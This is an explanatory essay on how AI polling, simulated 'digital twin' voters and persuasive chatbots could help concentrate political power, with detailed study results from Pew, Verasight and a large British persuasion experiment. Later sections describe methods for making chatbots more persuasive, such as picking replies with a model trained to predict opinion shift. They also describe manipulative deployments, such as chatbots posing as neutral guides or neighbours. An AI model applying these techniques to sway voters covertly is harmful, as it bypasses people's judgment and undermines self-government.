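# How AI-enabled opinion measurement and persuasion could concentrate political power

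## Why knowing and shaping public opinion gives power

Public opinion is what the people in a political community think about public matters. Rulers have long tried to learn it and change it. Since the 1930s they have measured it mainly through opinion polls, which use a small sample to estimate what the whole population thinks. Artificial intelligence makes both measurement and persuasion cheaper. Software can now interview citizens by telephone, predict how they would react to an unannounced proposal, and draft a speech to promote it. People disagree about how well these tools work, and about what would happen to self-government if they worked well and only a few people controlled them.

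The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh surveys its citizens about public services on a large scale. In 2017 it set up the Real Time Governance Society, an office under its chief minister, who heads the state government. According to the policy institute IMPRI, the office pools data from 26 departments, covers more than 50 million people and has a call center that can handle 1.5 million calls a day. Automated calls, WhatsApp messages and QR codes ask citizens whether pensions, electricity and municipal services reach them. The government says the chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, reviews the results himself. According to The Federal's *Does Andhra's ‘Satisfaction Levels’ model truly capture ground reality?*, he told his district heads that satisfaction had risen from 68 to 74 percent and reportedly ordered them to add 1.5 percent every month.

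Telugu360 reported that in one of the surveys, 27.4 percent of households complained of drugs in their area and 27.8 percent of respondents were worried about women's safety in public places. In August 2026 Naidu called for extensive publicity for the government's measures against cannabis use and crimes against women, according to Deccan Chronicle's *CM Naidu Seeks Better Citizen Services Based on Public Feedback* (2026). Such publicity is legitimate, because a government that acts on a complaint has good reason to tell people so.

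Campaigns and governments elsewhere are trying out forecasting and persuasion. Both use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text, mostly by having them predict the next word, and then train them further to follow instructions. The models can then hold a conversation, summarize ten thousand written complaints or argue for a policy, though Tavares (2025) warns in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy* that they sound just as polished when they are wrong. Key (2026), in *It’s kind of like magic*, describes a British company, Prime Radiant, that was building a tool for a mayoral race out of synthetic respondents, which are simulated voters that answer as a person of a given description might. The tool would suggest what canvassers should talk about on each street. In November 2026, a newspaper photographed an aide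 to the British prime minister asking ChatGPT for feedback on a speech, and the chatbot suggested ways to make it "more emotive" (The Journal, *Burnham writes 'most' of his speeches, Downing Street says*).

Together, these tools would let a leader read the day's complaints after lunch, test three replies on simulated voters, and release the best one before the evening news. Each tool already exists, although press accounts of Andhra Pradesh describe only asking people for their opinions and publicizing the response, not testing it on simulated voters. The question is whether a leader or small group with such tools could win office and then become very hard to remove, and whether that would matter if most people approved of them throughout.

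### What a poll is, and what a bigger one cannot fix

A poll rests on chance. If a pollster draws 1,000 names at random, so that every adult has the same chance of selection, and all of them answer, then the share who say yes will differ from the share in the whole country only by the luck of the draw. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call this the microcosm hypothesis. The luck has a known size, the margin of error:

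1.96 × √(0.25/n)

Here n is the number of people in the sample. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, which measures how much answers vary when the public splits evenly, which is when they vary most. The 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to cover 95 of every 100 samples the pollster might have drawn. The margin is about 3.1 percentage points with n = 1,000 and about 1 point with n = 10,000, almost regardless of the country's size. Ten times as many interviews therefore make the poll about three times as precise.

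National polls are much less precise for individual regions. The American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946) pointed out that a national sample of 2,500 leaves only about 50 people for each of the then 48 states. The margin of error is then 2 points for the country and about 14 for an average state. Cheap interviewing matters most for these regional estimates, because a ruler seldom needs a more precise national figure but would very much like to know what each district thinks.

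The formula accounts only for chance error in who is sampled. In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* ran a mail-in poll that reached millions of people and had correctly predicted the previous five presidential elections. But the magazine took its addresses from lists of car and telephone owners, who were better off than the electorate, and it failed to predict Franklin Roosevelt's victory over Alfred Landon. More ballots from the same lists would not have corrected this bias. George Gallup and two competitors correctly predicted the winner with a fraction of the responses (Igo 2006, *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy*).

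The interviewer's identity can also bias a poll. The psychologist Daniel Katz found in 1942 that working people gave markedly different answers about labor and the war to white-collar interviewers than to working-class ones, though both groups of interviewers had the same instructions. In Andhra Pradesh, the government conducts the survey. Critics in The Federal note that the state already holds people's contact details, so many may hesitate to complain on an official call. Social scientists use the term preference falsification for stating a public view that differs from one's private view because of pressure or fear. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of citizens are satisfied and that a third of the others say they are, to be safe. The dashboard would show 73 percent. Calling more people would not correct this error, even though a million and a half random answers would have a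 margin of error below a tenth of a point. Naidu has ordered a technical audit of the survey calls, according to Telugu360, but such an audit should detect a faulty calling list more easily than answers distorted by fear.

Pollsters correct unrepresentative samples by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. The Straits Times' *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling* gives the example of a survey whose respondents are 80 percent Republican and 20 percent Democratic, in a country that the pollster believes is evenly split. Each Republican then counts as 0.625 of a person and each Democrat as 2.5. If 30 percent of the Republicans and 70 percent of the Democrats favor some measure, the raw result is 38 percent in favor and the published result is 50 percent. The correction is only as accurate as the pollster's estimate of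 the country's partisan split, and it assumes that the Democrats who answered think like those who did not. In 2016 Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave five pollsters the same raw data, and their results spanned a range of 5 percent, wider than the usual margin of error.

### Sampling, forecasting, shaping and reporting

People use "reading the public" to describe at least four different activities. One is sampling opinion, which means asking some people what they think now to estimate what everyone thinks. Another is forecasting, which means predicting what people will think or do later, or what they would think if something happened. An excellent sample can still yield a bad forecast, because people change their minds.

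Shaping opinion means changing what people think. The recent Reuters article *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes a consultant's plan for a candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The consultant would create hundreds of pages and citations for chatbots to pick up, track what the chatbots tell voters, and keep changing the pages until the answers match the candidate's platform. Reporting opinion means telling others what the public thinks, and whoever does it can choose what to pass on. A 1959 article that Igo quotes said the beauty of a private poll is that the candidate who pays for it may publish the good parts and suppress the rest.

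The same office often does several of these at once. Roosevelt, who adopted polling early, used it more to win Americans over to things he had already decided to do than to discover what they wanted. His administration's pollsters attached advice to every report "on how the attitude reported might be corrected". Naidu's monthly target mixes the activities differently. A district head who must gain another 1.5 points can repair the water supply or advertise, and the dashboard does not show which they did.

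AI makes it easier to confuse measuring public opinion with predicting or shaping it. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure for how many people trust their doctors and nurses. According to Key, the figure came from a simulation by the start-up Aaru, which had not questioned anyone, and the story did not mention this at first. It therefore presented a prediction of people's answers as their actual answers. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, argues in an interview with Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that simulations can also shape opinion. She says that politicians tell the public what it thinks and people adjust to what they hear, so if politicians get their impression from a simulation, the simulation ends up forming the opinion it was supposed to reflect.

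### Why unelected rulers need opinion too

Elected leaders and their parties need votes to stay in office, so they have an interest in knowing and shaping public opinion. The political scientist James Bisbee says in Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026) that politicians rely "deeply" on polls to understand the public mood and adjust what they do.

A general who has abolished elections still has to collect taxes, fill an army and keep the trains running. He doesn't have enough police to compel everyone, so he needs most people to obey voluntarily most of the time. Even democracies at war see public opinion as a source of this cooperation. Elmo Roper, Gallup's main competitor, recalled selling opinion research to the American army, the navy and the War Production Board, none of which had to win elections.

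Even rule by force depends on opinion. David Hume argued in his essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that a sultan may drive his unarmed subjects like beasts, but he has to lead his own guards by what they believe. What the guards believe about one another matters as much as what they think of the sultan. An officer who despises the ruler will still carry out orders if he expects the other officers to do so, because anyone who mutinies alone will be hanged, while an officer who likes the ruler may desert if he expects everyone else to. The ruler is safest when his support is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it and knows that everyone else does too. He can therefore use a figure like 74 percent support both to learn where the trouble is and, by making sure everyone hears it, to make his support common knowledge.

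### Gallup against Blumer

People have disputed whether polls measure public opinion at all almost since polling began. Gallup, who launched his syndicated poll in 1935, built his case on the British writer James Bryce's complaint in the 1880s that government by opinion suffers from "the difficulty of ascertaining it". In the passage, which the American Historical Association reprints, Bryce argued that an election can at best test how people divide between two or three major parties, and that America already had too many elections to add more. Gallup thought polls would solve this problem by supplying "a continuous chart of the opinions of the man in the street". He also thought they would break the hold of pressure groups, which he described as "minorities representing themselves as the majority". Roper argued that polls were more democratic than elections because they also reached people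 who never voted.

The polling firm George Gallup founded still makes this case, noting that a member of the US House of Representatives speaks for more than 700,000 people on average and cannot learn what they think from letters and town halls. Large majorities of Americans agree that elections are not enough and want the government to find out their views in between, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *UMD US Democracy Report 2026* (2026).

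The sociologist Herbert Blumer replied in *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling*, a paper he read in December 1947 and published the next year. He argued that polls would miss public opinion even if the samples were good and every answer were valid. In his account, a society consists of organized groups, such as unions, corporations and farmers' associations, which differ greatly in power. Opinion forms as their leaders take positions and clash. It has an effect only when it reaches someone who must make a decision, such as a legislator or an administrator. That person weighs each view by its backing, including how well organized its supporters are, whether they will make trouble, and whether they will still remember in a year. A poll counts all answers equally and doesn't show whether a respondent is an archbishop or an itinerant laborer.

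Gallup's side argued that polls predict elections. Blumer agreed, but denied that this supported their case. Sampling separate individuals works for voting, as it does for toothpaste purchases, because votes are separate acts of equal weight. Lobbying and petitioning do not add up in that way. When others said that public opinion *ought* to be a sum of equal views, he replied that they were proposing a dubious reform of society rather than describing it. He allowed in a footnote that a poll could at best serve as a "corrective supplement".

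Despite their quarrel, Gallup and Blumer both saw that organized groups have influence beyond their numbers. Gallup thought this was a problem, while Blumer thought it was how a society works. Blumer's description is the more accurate one, but it is a weak objection to Gallup's ideal, since the fact that archbishops have more influence than laborers does not show that they should. It seems safest to use "public opinion" to mean the views that people hold, and to treat both poll percentages and lobbyists' letters as imperfect evidence of those views. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between beliefs and the responses that instruments elicit, and warns that AI can blur the difference between measuring opinion and manufacturing it.

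For a ruler, the most useful part of Blumer's paper is his list of questions that no poll in 1948 could answer. A government that calls named citizens and can match their answers to its own records could begin to answer them. It could see which trades and towns the complaints come from, and perhaps whether anyone there is organizing. It might then fix the grievance or act against the organizers early. Either way, it would learn of the discontent before the discontented had become a group that anyone needed to take into account, and so before they had public opinion, in Blumer's sense, on their side.

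### Popularity, power and legitimacy

Popularity is public approval. Power is the ability to make decisions that others carry out. Legitimacy is the right to rule, and theories differ on whether it comes from fair procedures, doing what people want, or something else.

Popularity, power and legitimacy can each exist without the other two. Diana, Princess of Wales, was enormously popular after her divorce in 1996, but she had no political power and no claim to it. Myanmar's generals held power after their coup of February 2021, although crowds protested against them and their opponents had won the annulled election by a wide margin. Isabel Perón was still Argentina's constitutional president on the day in March 1976 when the army arrested her. She had the right to govern on any ordinary reading of the law, but no means of doing so and few people willing to defend her.

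In a working democracy the three usually overlap, so people easily confuse them. Donald Trump's approval among American adults fell from 47 percent in February 2025 to 34 percent in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026). The drop did not reduce the legal powers of his office or undo the election that put him there. Naidu's 74 percent is likewise a claim about popularity. His right to govern Andhra Pradesh comes from an election, and on the usual view of elections it would be just as strong if the figure were 40 percent.

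## Measuring and forecasting opinion with AI

Naidu's 74 percent comes from people who answered an official survey. AI can make such surveys cheaper. It can also sort what people write unprompted, help estimate opinion in districts where pollsters interviewed few people, and simulate respondents. Simulation is the cheapest of these methods and the easiest to get wrong, because it relies on a description of a person rather than anything that person said about the question.

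### Interviews, complaints and districts

An AI interview requires a willing person, a list of topics, and a language model connected to software that turns speech into text and back. After each answer, the model uses the conversation so far to write the next question, so it can ask someone who complains about the buses what is wrong with the service. Another model can then sort the transcript into categories for counting. Fintan Smith, whose start-up uses such voice agents, told Key that they can triple the richness of what people say, though some respondents refuse to talk to a chatbot. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI moderators of group discussions repeated themselves, because everyday speech is so fragmentary that the software could not tell whether anyone had answered.

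Software makes it affordable to contact large numbers of people, but those who agree to an interview may still be unusual. Only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans whom a pollster calls or texts complete an interview, according to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). At 1 percent, 1,000 interviews take 100,000 attempts. Pew Research Center has warned that when anyone can join an online survey, bots can fill it in for money.

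Monitoring text avoids asking people anything. Campaigns have trawled social media for reactions to the news for a decade or more, according to Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling*, and governments can do the same with complaints. Staff typically label a few hundred messages by hand, a model labels the rest, and a program counts the labels. The raw count can be badly wrong. Suppose that 5 percent of messages are about water, and that the model recognizes 90 percent of them but also puts 5 percent of all other messages under water. The dashboard then shows

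0.90 × 5 + 0.05 × 95 = 9.25 percent,

almost twice the true share. An analyst who has measured both error rates can work back to the 5 percent. And if water complaints rise to 15 percent, the dashboard rises to 17.75, so even the uncorrected figure reveals that something has happened. No such correction exists for the people who never write in, whether from contentment, fear or lack of time.

For opinion in small areas, pollsters use a statistical method called multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP. It is older than language models. A national survey of 10,000 people contains about 15 for each of Britain's 650 parliamentary constituencies, far too few to report separately. MRP first uses all 10,000 to estimate how answers vary with age, education, past vote and region. Where a constituency has few respondents, the method pulls its estimate toward what similar places suggest.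 It then uses census figures to count how many people of each type live there:

district estimate = sum over all types of (share of residents who are that type × predicted support in that type)

If 30 percent of non-graduates and 55 percent of graduates favor a measure, estimated support is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 55 = 40 percent in a district where 60 percent of people lack a degree, and 50 percent in a district where only 20 percent lack one. These estimates can be made even if nobody in either district answered the survey. This also means MRP can miss a purely local grievance, such as a hospital closure, unless the survey reached enough people nearby.

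### Simulated voters from 1960 to 2023

The idea of simulating voters is also older than language models. In 1960 the Simulmatics Corporation, a new company with several social scientists on its staff, simulated the American electorate for the Democrats. For the project, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Robert Abelson took old polls covering more than 100,000 interviews and sorted the respondents into 480 types by traits such as region, religion, income and party. For each type, the computer stored past answers on about fifty issues. To estimate what would happen if John F. Kennedy's Catholicism dominated the campaign, the researchers wrote rules for which types would switch sides and by how much. Their ranking of the states correlated at about 0.8 with the actual result. They advised Kennedy to confront the religious issue openly, and he did, though probably not because of their report.

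In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a language model. They gave GPT-3 short descriptions of thousands of real respondents to American election surveys between 2012 and 2020, and had it predict each person's vote. Its predictions matched the actual votes 90 percent of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* When the researchers asked for four words about Democrats or Republicans, GPT-3 usually complied but occasionally wrote a short essay or nothing, much as people do. Argyle's group called this likeness "algorithmic fidelity".

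The result was promising, but the test was fairly easy. Party and ideology are strong predictors of how someone votes, and the model's training data may have included coverage of these elections. Verasight points out that a test on past results cannot distinguish prediction from recall. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues found that synthetic answers vary much less than human ones, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

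Digital twins were supposed to do better by using far more information about each person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a project in which researchers built twins of over 1,000 people from long interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent on a standard social survey. Relative accuracy is how often a twin matched its human, divided by how often the human gave the same answers again two weeks later. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, a score of 85 percent means that the twin was right on 68 percent of the questions. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a more recent study, which found that twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they imitate.

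### Pew's twins

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026) reported a harder test. Pew's researchers took three surveys of its panel of randomly selected American adults and built a twin for each person they included: 6,700 for the January 2026 survey, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April.

For each twin, Pew Research Center supplied a real person's age, education, income, county, church attendance and votes in 2022 and 2024, along with their answers to 71 items from a long political survey in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in the role of a social scientist, then wrote a short commentary on what each profile implied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered the questionnaire as that person, one question at a time, with its earlier answers in view. The twin took the survey in Spanish if the person had. Pew then weighted the twins the same way it weights people.

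Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the human results by an average of 12 percentage points. The average gap was 11.3 points in January, 11.2 in April, and 14.7 in March, when the survey dealt with world affairs and factual knowledge. The gap exceeded 15 points on about 28 percent of the questions. Chance explains very little of the difference, since even the smallest of the three samples has a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

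The twins were least accurate for Republicans and people who lean Republican, with an average error of 16.1 points, and for Black adults, with 15.1. Errors were also high for people who never attended college and people who seldom use the internet. Even for college graduates, the best-simulated group that Pew Research Center lists, the average error was 11.9 points. Many of the errors look like stereotypes. Of the Hispanic twins, 97 percent were likely to follow the soccer World Cup, compared with 42 percent of Hispanic adults. Nearly all the Republican twins had a favorable view of Israel, compared with 58 percent of actual Republicans. The twins also overstated how much people know. Of the twins, 98 percent could identify a right that the First Amendment guarantees, compared with 52 percent of the humans.

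The twins' answers were also less varied than people's. According to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47 percent of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. Among the humans, every answer was chosen by someone. For instance, 11 percent of Americans want abortion to be illegal in all cases, but no twin gave that answer. A politician would want to know about such people, because those with the strongest views are often the ones who march, donate and organize.

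The results also depended on the model. When Pew reran the January survey with GPT-5.1 instead of Opus, the average error rose from 11.4 to 13.3 points. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) describes opposite distortions: GPT's answers tended toward the ends of a scale and Opus's toward the middle. In the human survey, 74 percent of Republicans liked the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Opus put this at 85 percent, while GPT had 63 percent of Republicans disliking him. A strategist with only one of these simulations could not tell which kind of error it contained.

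Two facts weaken the conclusion that AI cannot do this. First, Pew's business is surveying humans, so it may have an interest in the result, although it also uses AI to sort open-ended answers and write code. Second, Pew used a demanding method, adding up the answers of individual twins. It acknowledges that asking a model directly for the national percentage is generally more accurate, but it wanted to see where the individual answers went wrong. The 12-point figure therefore applies to twins, and a forecaster who only wants a national figure might do better by asking for it directly.

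### Why a missed shift is worse than a wrong level

Pew's figures for approval of President Trump, in percent, show a problem that the average error hides:

| | Humans, January | Twins, January | Humans, April | Twins, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 46 | 34 | 46 |
| Republicans and leaners | 72 | 88 | 69 | 88 |
| Democrats and leaners | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |

Simulated opinion figures can still be useful to a leader if they are always wrong by the same amount. Subtracting January's figure from April's cancels the error and gives the true change in opinion, even if the size of the error is unknown. If it is known, the leader can also subtract it from any figure to get the true level. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) applies a more careful version of this idea. It measures a model's errors on 33 survey estimates from 2016 and uses them to allow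 for the likely error on 33 estimates from 2020. The method assumes that the earlier errors are a fair guide to the later ones.

The twins put Trump's approval at 46 percent in both January and April, which was 9 points too high in January and 12 points too high in April. If someone in the White House had subtracted 9 points in April to correct for the January error, they would still have got 37 percent and missed the fall to 34. The twins had already missed a much larger fall, from 47 percent in February 2025, at the start of Trump's term, to 37 percent in January. This isn't very surprising, because almost nothing in the inputs changed between January and April. The twins' profiles held votes from 2024 and opinions from 2025, and the model's training had ended before some of the events in question.

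Leaders mostly act on changes in opinion. They want to know whether yesterday's announcement lost them support, and with whom. In this case, approval had fallen most since early 2025 among Republicans, from 84 percent to 69, and they were the group the twins got wrong. The twins also got Republicans wrong on the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Pew Research Center found that 93 percent of Republican twins approved of the American strikes, compared with 67 percent of actual Republicans. A president relying on the simulation would have believed that his party supported the strikes almost unanimously, when a third of it did not.

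Fresh interviews can repair this, and fewer of them may be enough if twins do part of the work. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Key that combining real and synthetic respondents is "kind of like magic". The usual approach is to simulate everyone, interview some of the same people, and correct for the difference:

corrected estimate = average of all twins + average of (human − twin) among those interviewed

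The benefit depends on the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they model. With a very large number of twins and the best weighting, 500 interviews are worth about 1,400 interviews without twins if the correlation is 0.8, but only about 550 if it is 0.3. If the interviews aren't recent, the correction will be as out of date as the twins.

### The best results for simulation

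Some of the most favorable evidence comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of humans and so has an interest in the opposite result. In June 2026, Morris and colleagues, writing for Verasight, tried to build the strongest simulation they could. They drew 1,000 anonymous people from census records and added facts about where each one lived. They then used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 gave the probability that such a person would choose each answer to 16 questions, and the researchers weighted the results to match the population.

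The simulation came within 2.1 points of the human figure for approval of Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, about as close as a second real poll of 1,000 people would come. But the average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points, and the error was 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. Going from 500 simulated people to 5,000 lowered the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because a larger sample reduces only chance error. The good results also depended on recent human interviews, which the company says would cost about $65,000 to $70,000.

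This simulation made Democrats and Republicans too alike, while Pew's often made them too different. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) suggests a reason. In its experiments, simulated voters with full political profiles exaggerated the hostility between the parties, and removing parts of the profiles reduced that hostility. No version matched all three human benchmarks. The amount of polarization in a simulated public therefore depends partly on how its profiles are written.

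The November 2026 elections tested AI forecasts against results that no model could have seen in training. Five weeks earlier, Verasight had used GPT-6 to simulate 14 Senate races with 1,000 simulated voters per state, adjusting the mix of voters to match the 2024 results and Pew's figures on party identification. It scored the forecasts by their root-mean-square error on the margin between the parties, which gives extra weight to big misses. The simulation's error was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the day of the simulation. The simulation picked 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls picked 10.

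The simulation compares better with the polls if a campaign only wants to know which states are more promising than others. It overestimated Republicans by an average of 5.7 points, and the polls did so by 3.8. Without that average lean, the error is about 6.0 points for the simulation (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and about 5.1 points for the polls (√(6.4² − 3.8²)), a small difference for only 14 races. But anyone could have ranked the states reasonably well from the 2024 results, so it is hard to say how much the language model added.

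Human polls were also inaccurate that year. Final polling averages underestimated the Democrats by an average of 4.75 points across the 12 contested Senate races examined in Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?*, and were too low in every one. For the House elections, *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated voters life stories, memories of events and, in some cases, news to read, then used MRP to produce national and district estimates. The simulation put the Democratic lead at 18.7 points. The polling average at the time was 8.7, so the simulation appeared to be 10 points too high. The actual lead was about 13 to 14 points, according to Strength In Numbers' *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate*, so the simulation was about 5 points too high and the polling average about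 5 points too low.

This is evidence in favor of simulation, though a single national figure is weak evidence. One simulation in 2026 also leaned Republican while another leaned Democratic, so a campaign could not have known beforehand which way to correct. The better human polls were more accurate than both the simulation and the average. One of them, from Strength In Numbers and Verasight, put the Democrats ahead by 12.

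### How campaigns use simulation, and when they should

Campaigns are already using simulated voters, though the evidence on them is unsettled. Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023) quoted a strategist who had asked synthetic swing voters and synthetic Trump supporters about Trump running again, and found their answers indistinguishable from those of real people. Aaru, the company behind the simulated figure in Axios, advertises that clients use its technology to select candidates for office. The Spectator reported in 2025 that Morgan McSweeney, then the British prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. Key points out that ministers often seem to leak budget plans to see who objects, and then look weak when they retreat. With a simulated public, they could test a plan in private. But Jon Nash of Prime Radiant says policymakers have little interest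 in synthetic evidence so far, because it lacks credibility.

Novelli and colleagues have proposed rules for when a political party can safely use language models to simulate focus groups, which are guided discussions among typically six to ten people. The rules depend first on the party's purpose. Simulation is unsuitable for learning how people make sense of an issue together, however low the stakes. Language models tend to be agreeable, slip out of their assigned roles, and lose minority views, so they produce a consensus that a real group might never reach. Simulation can help a party compare messages or see how sensitive a plan is to its assumptions, but its suitability then also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how firmly the simulation is based on data about real people.

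For internal brainstorming, invented characters are enough. For limited decisions that are fairly easy to reverse, such as scheduling or drafting answers to common questions, the simulation should be based on real data, preferably with a quick check on humans. For paid advertising or voter targeting, the simulation may only suggest what to test next, and the party must try the message on real people before using it. In unsettled times, such as after a scandal or a change of leader, Novelli and colleagues would send the party back to live groups, which is consistent with what Pew later found about sudden changes.

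The rules seem sensible, but they are based on a reading of other people's research, not on a trial with campaigns. The pressures of an election also discourage following them. Novelli and colleagues themselves expect strategists to choose a simulation that takes hours over live groups that take weeks, and party staff to lose the skill of interpreting real conversations as a result. They also worry that factions will commission simulations until one gives the answer they want, whereas cost limits how many human focus groups they can run.

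### What newer models could fix

Interviews with real people, combined with MRP to estimate results by district, are still the best of these methods for finding out what people think now. Sorting text works well for spotting a new complaint but poorly for estimating how many people share it. Simulation works best on questions that pollsters have asked many times and whose answers follow party lines. It works worst on new events, tradeoffs, strength of feeling, and what people don't know.

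Some of these faults, perhaps including the loss of variety, come from how developers build the models and could shrink. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares ordinary chatbots with base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to be helpful and polite, and argues that base models are better suited to simulating what people write. Matching profiles to people more closely should also help. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, found that simulated answers came closer to real ones when they assigned profiles to the right demographic groups, and that profiles built from survey answers worked better on new questions when they contained more past answers. Developers could presumably also train a model to reflect how little most people know about NATO.

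Groups that are poorly represented in the data are harder to simulate. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research in Singapore in which simulation was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. A better model might generalize from less data, but testing whether it did would require interviewing more Malay Singaporeans.

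Newer models have not yet brought steady improvement, though Pew Research Center expects that they could reduce the overall error. Morris and colleagues tried newer models, combinations of models and live news, but none of these helped reliably. Having the model reason step by step about each person did cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

Public reactions to something new are the hardest to simulate. Smith asked Key to imagine party leaders dressing up as chickens and running around Westminster hitting people, and doubted that a language model could even roughly predict how voters would react. An experienced politician could at least guess, and a future model might make a better prediction, but the leader would still have to ask real people to find out whether it was right.

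## Changing opinion with AI: what the experiments show

A president who learns that a third of his party opposes a war can change the policy or try to change their minds. Persuading people through conversation used to require volunteers to go door to door. A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and since 2024 researchers have run large experiments to test how well these conversations persuade people.

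In most of the experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group talks about something nonpolitical or doesn't talk at all. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. An effect of 10 points can occur without anyone changing sides, for example if the chatbot moves everyone from 60 to 70. Some experiments instead report the share of people who end up in favor, which is closer to a count of votes.

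### Persuasion, mobilization and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or prefers through communication, whether the claims are true or false. Mobilization means getting existing supporters to act, for example by voting or signing a petition. In a two-party race, persuading an opposing voter to switch sides changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. Mobilizing a supporter who would otherwise have stayed home changes it by one.

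Manipulation is harder to define, but one reasonable definition is influence that bypasses a person's judgment, usually by hiding something they would want to consider. Mobilization can be manipulative too, such as when a text message gives a made-up deadline to make people hurry.

A true but one-sided argument is ordinary persuasion as long as voters know whose side it comes from. Juries, for example, expect a lawyer to leave out the other side's best evidence, and they can allow for it. The company Convos builds chatbots for candidates and trains them entirely on the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). The answers from such a chatbot would be manipulative if it posed as a neutral guide, because voters would not know to allow for what it left out. A chatbot in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race came fairly close to doing this. Its makers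 said it would help voters "make an informed decision", though they also wanted to help one candidate, Chris Taylor. But the message that Wisconsin Public Radio obtained offered to explain Taylor's record "and why it matters", which most voters would probably recognize as campaigning.

Whether a false claim is manipulative or merely mistaken depends on whether the speaker knows it is false. This test is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear whether a model believes anything. It makes more sense to ask what the people who deploy the model know. A campaign that knows three in ten of its chatbot's claims are wrong, and deploys it anyway because voters won't notice, is doing something very close to lying.

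A chatbot that says only true things is still manipulative if it pretends to be a neighbor, because people reasonably give more credit to a neighbor with nothing to gain than to a campaign's software. The pretense doesn't seem to make the chatbot more persuasive, though. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had some chatbots introduce themselves as human and others as AI, and found no difference in their effect. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, according to Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Such rules respect a voter's right to know who is talking, but they may not make the chatbot less persuasive.

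### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by 6.9 points, and talking with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more.

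The researchers then varied the chatbots to see what made them more persuasive. Extra training aimed at persuasion helped most with open models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a given reply would shift the listener. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that the open models achieved without it. One model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the same method.

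Size mattered less than how a model was trained after its initial training. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had done this later training differently.

Personalization added even less. Hackenburg and colleagues report that giving the chatbot information about the person it was talking to raised the effect by 0.43 points, from a base of 8.5, and that no method of personalizing added more than 1 point. This is evidence against the common fear that a state with a file on every citizen could find the words most likely to sway each one. But the chatbot was given only the person's opinion, the reason for it and at most nine facts such as age and party. A government or company with years of someone's private messages might do better, which this experiment did not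 test.

These results imply that persuasion favors whoever has a record of past conversations and knows which replies worked, rather than whoever owns the biggest model or the most personal data. A large party or a chatbot company could collect such a record fairly easily. A new opposition group would find it harder, but it could use someone else's.

The most effective of eight instructions told the model to supply facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions and listens, both did worse than that general instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

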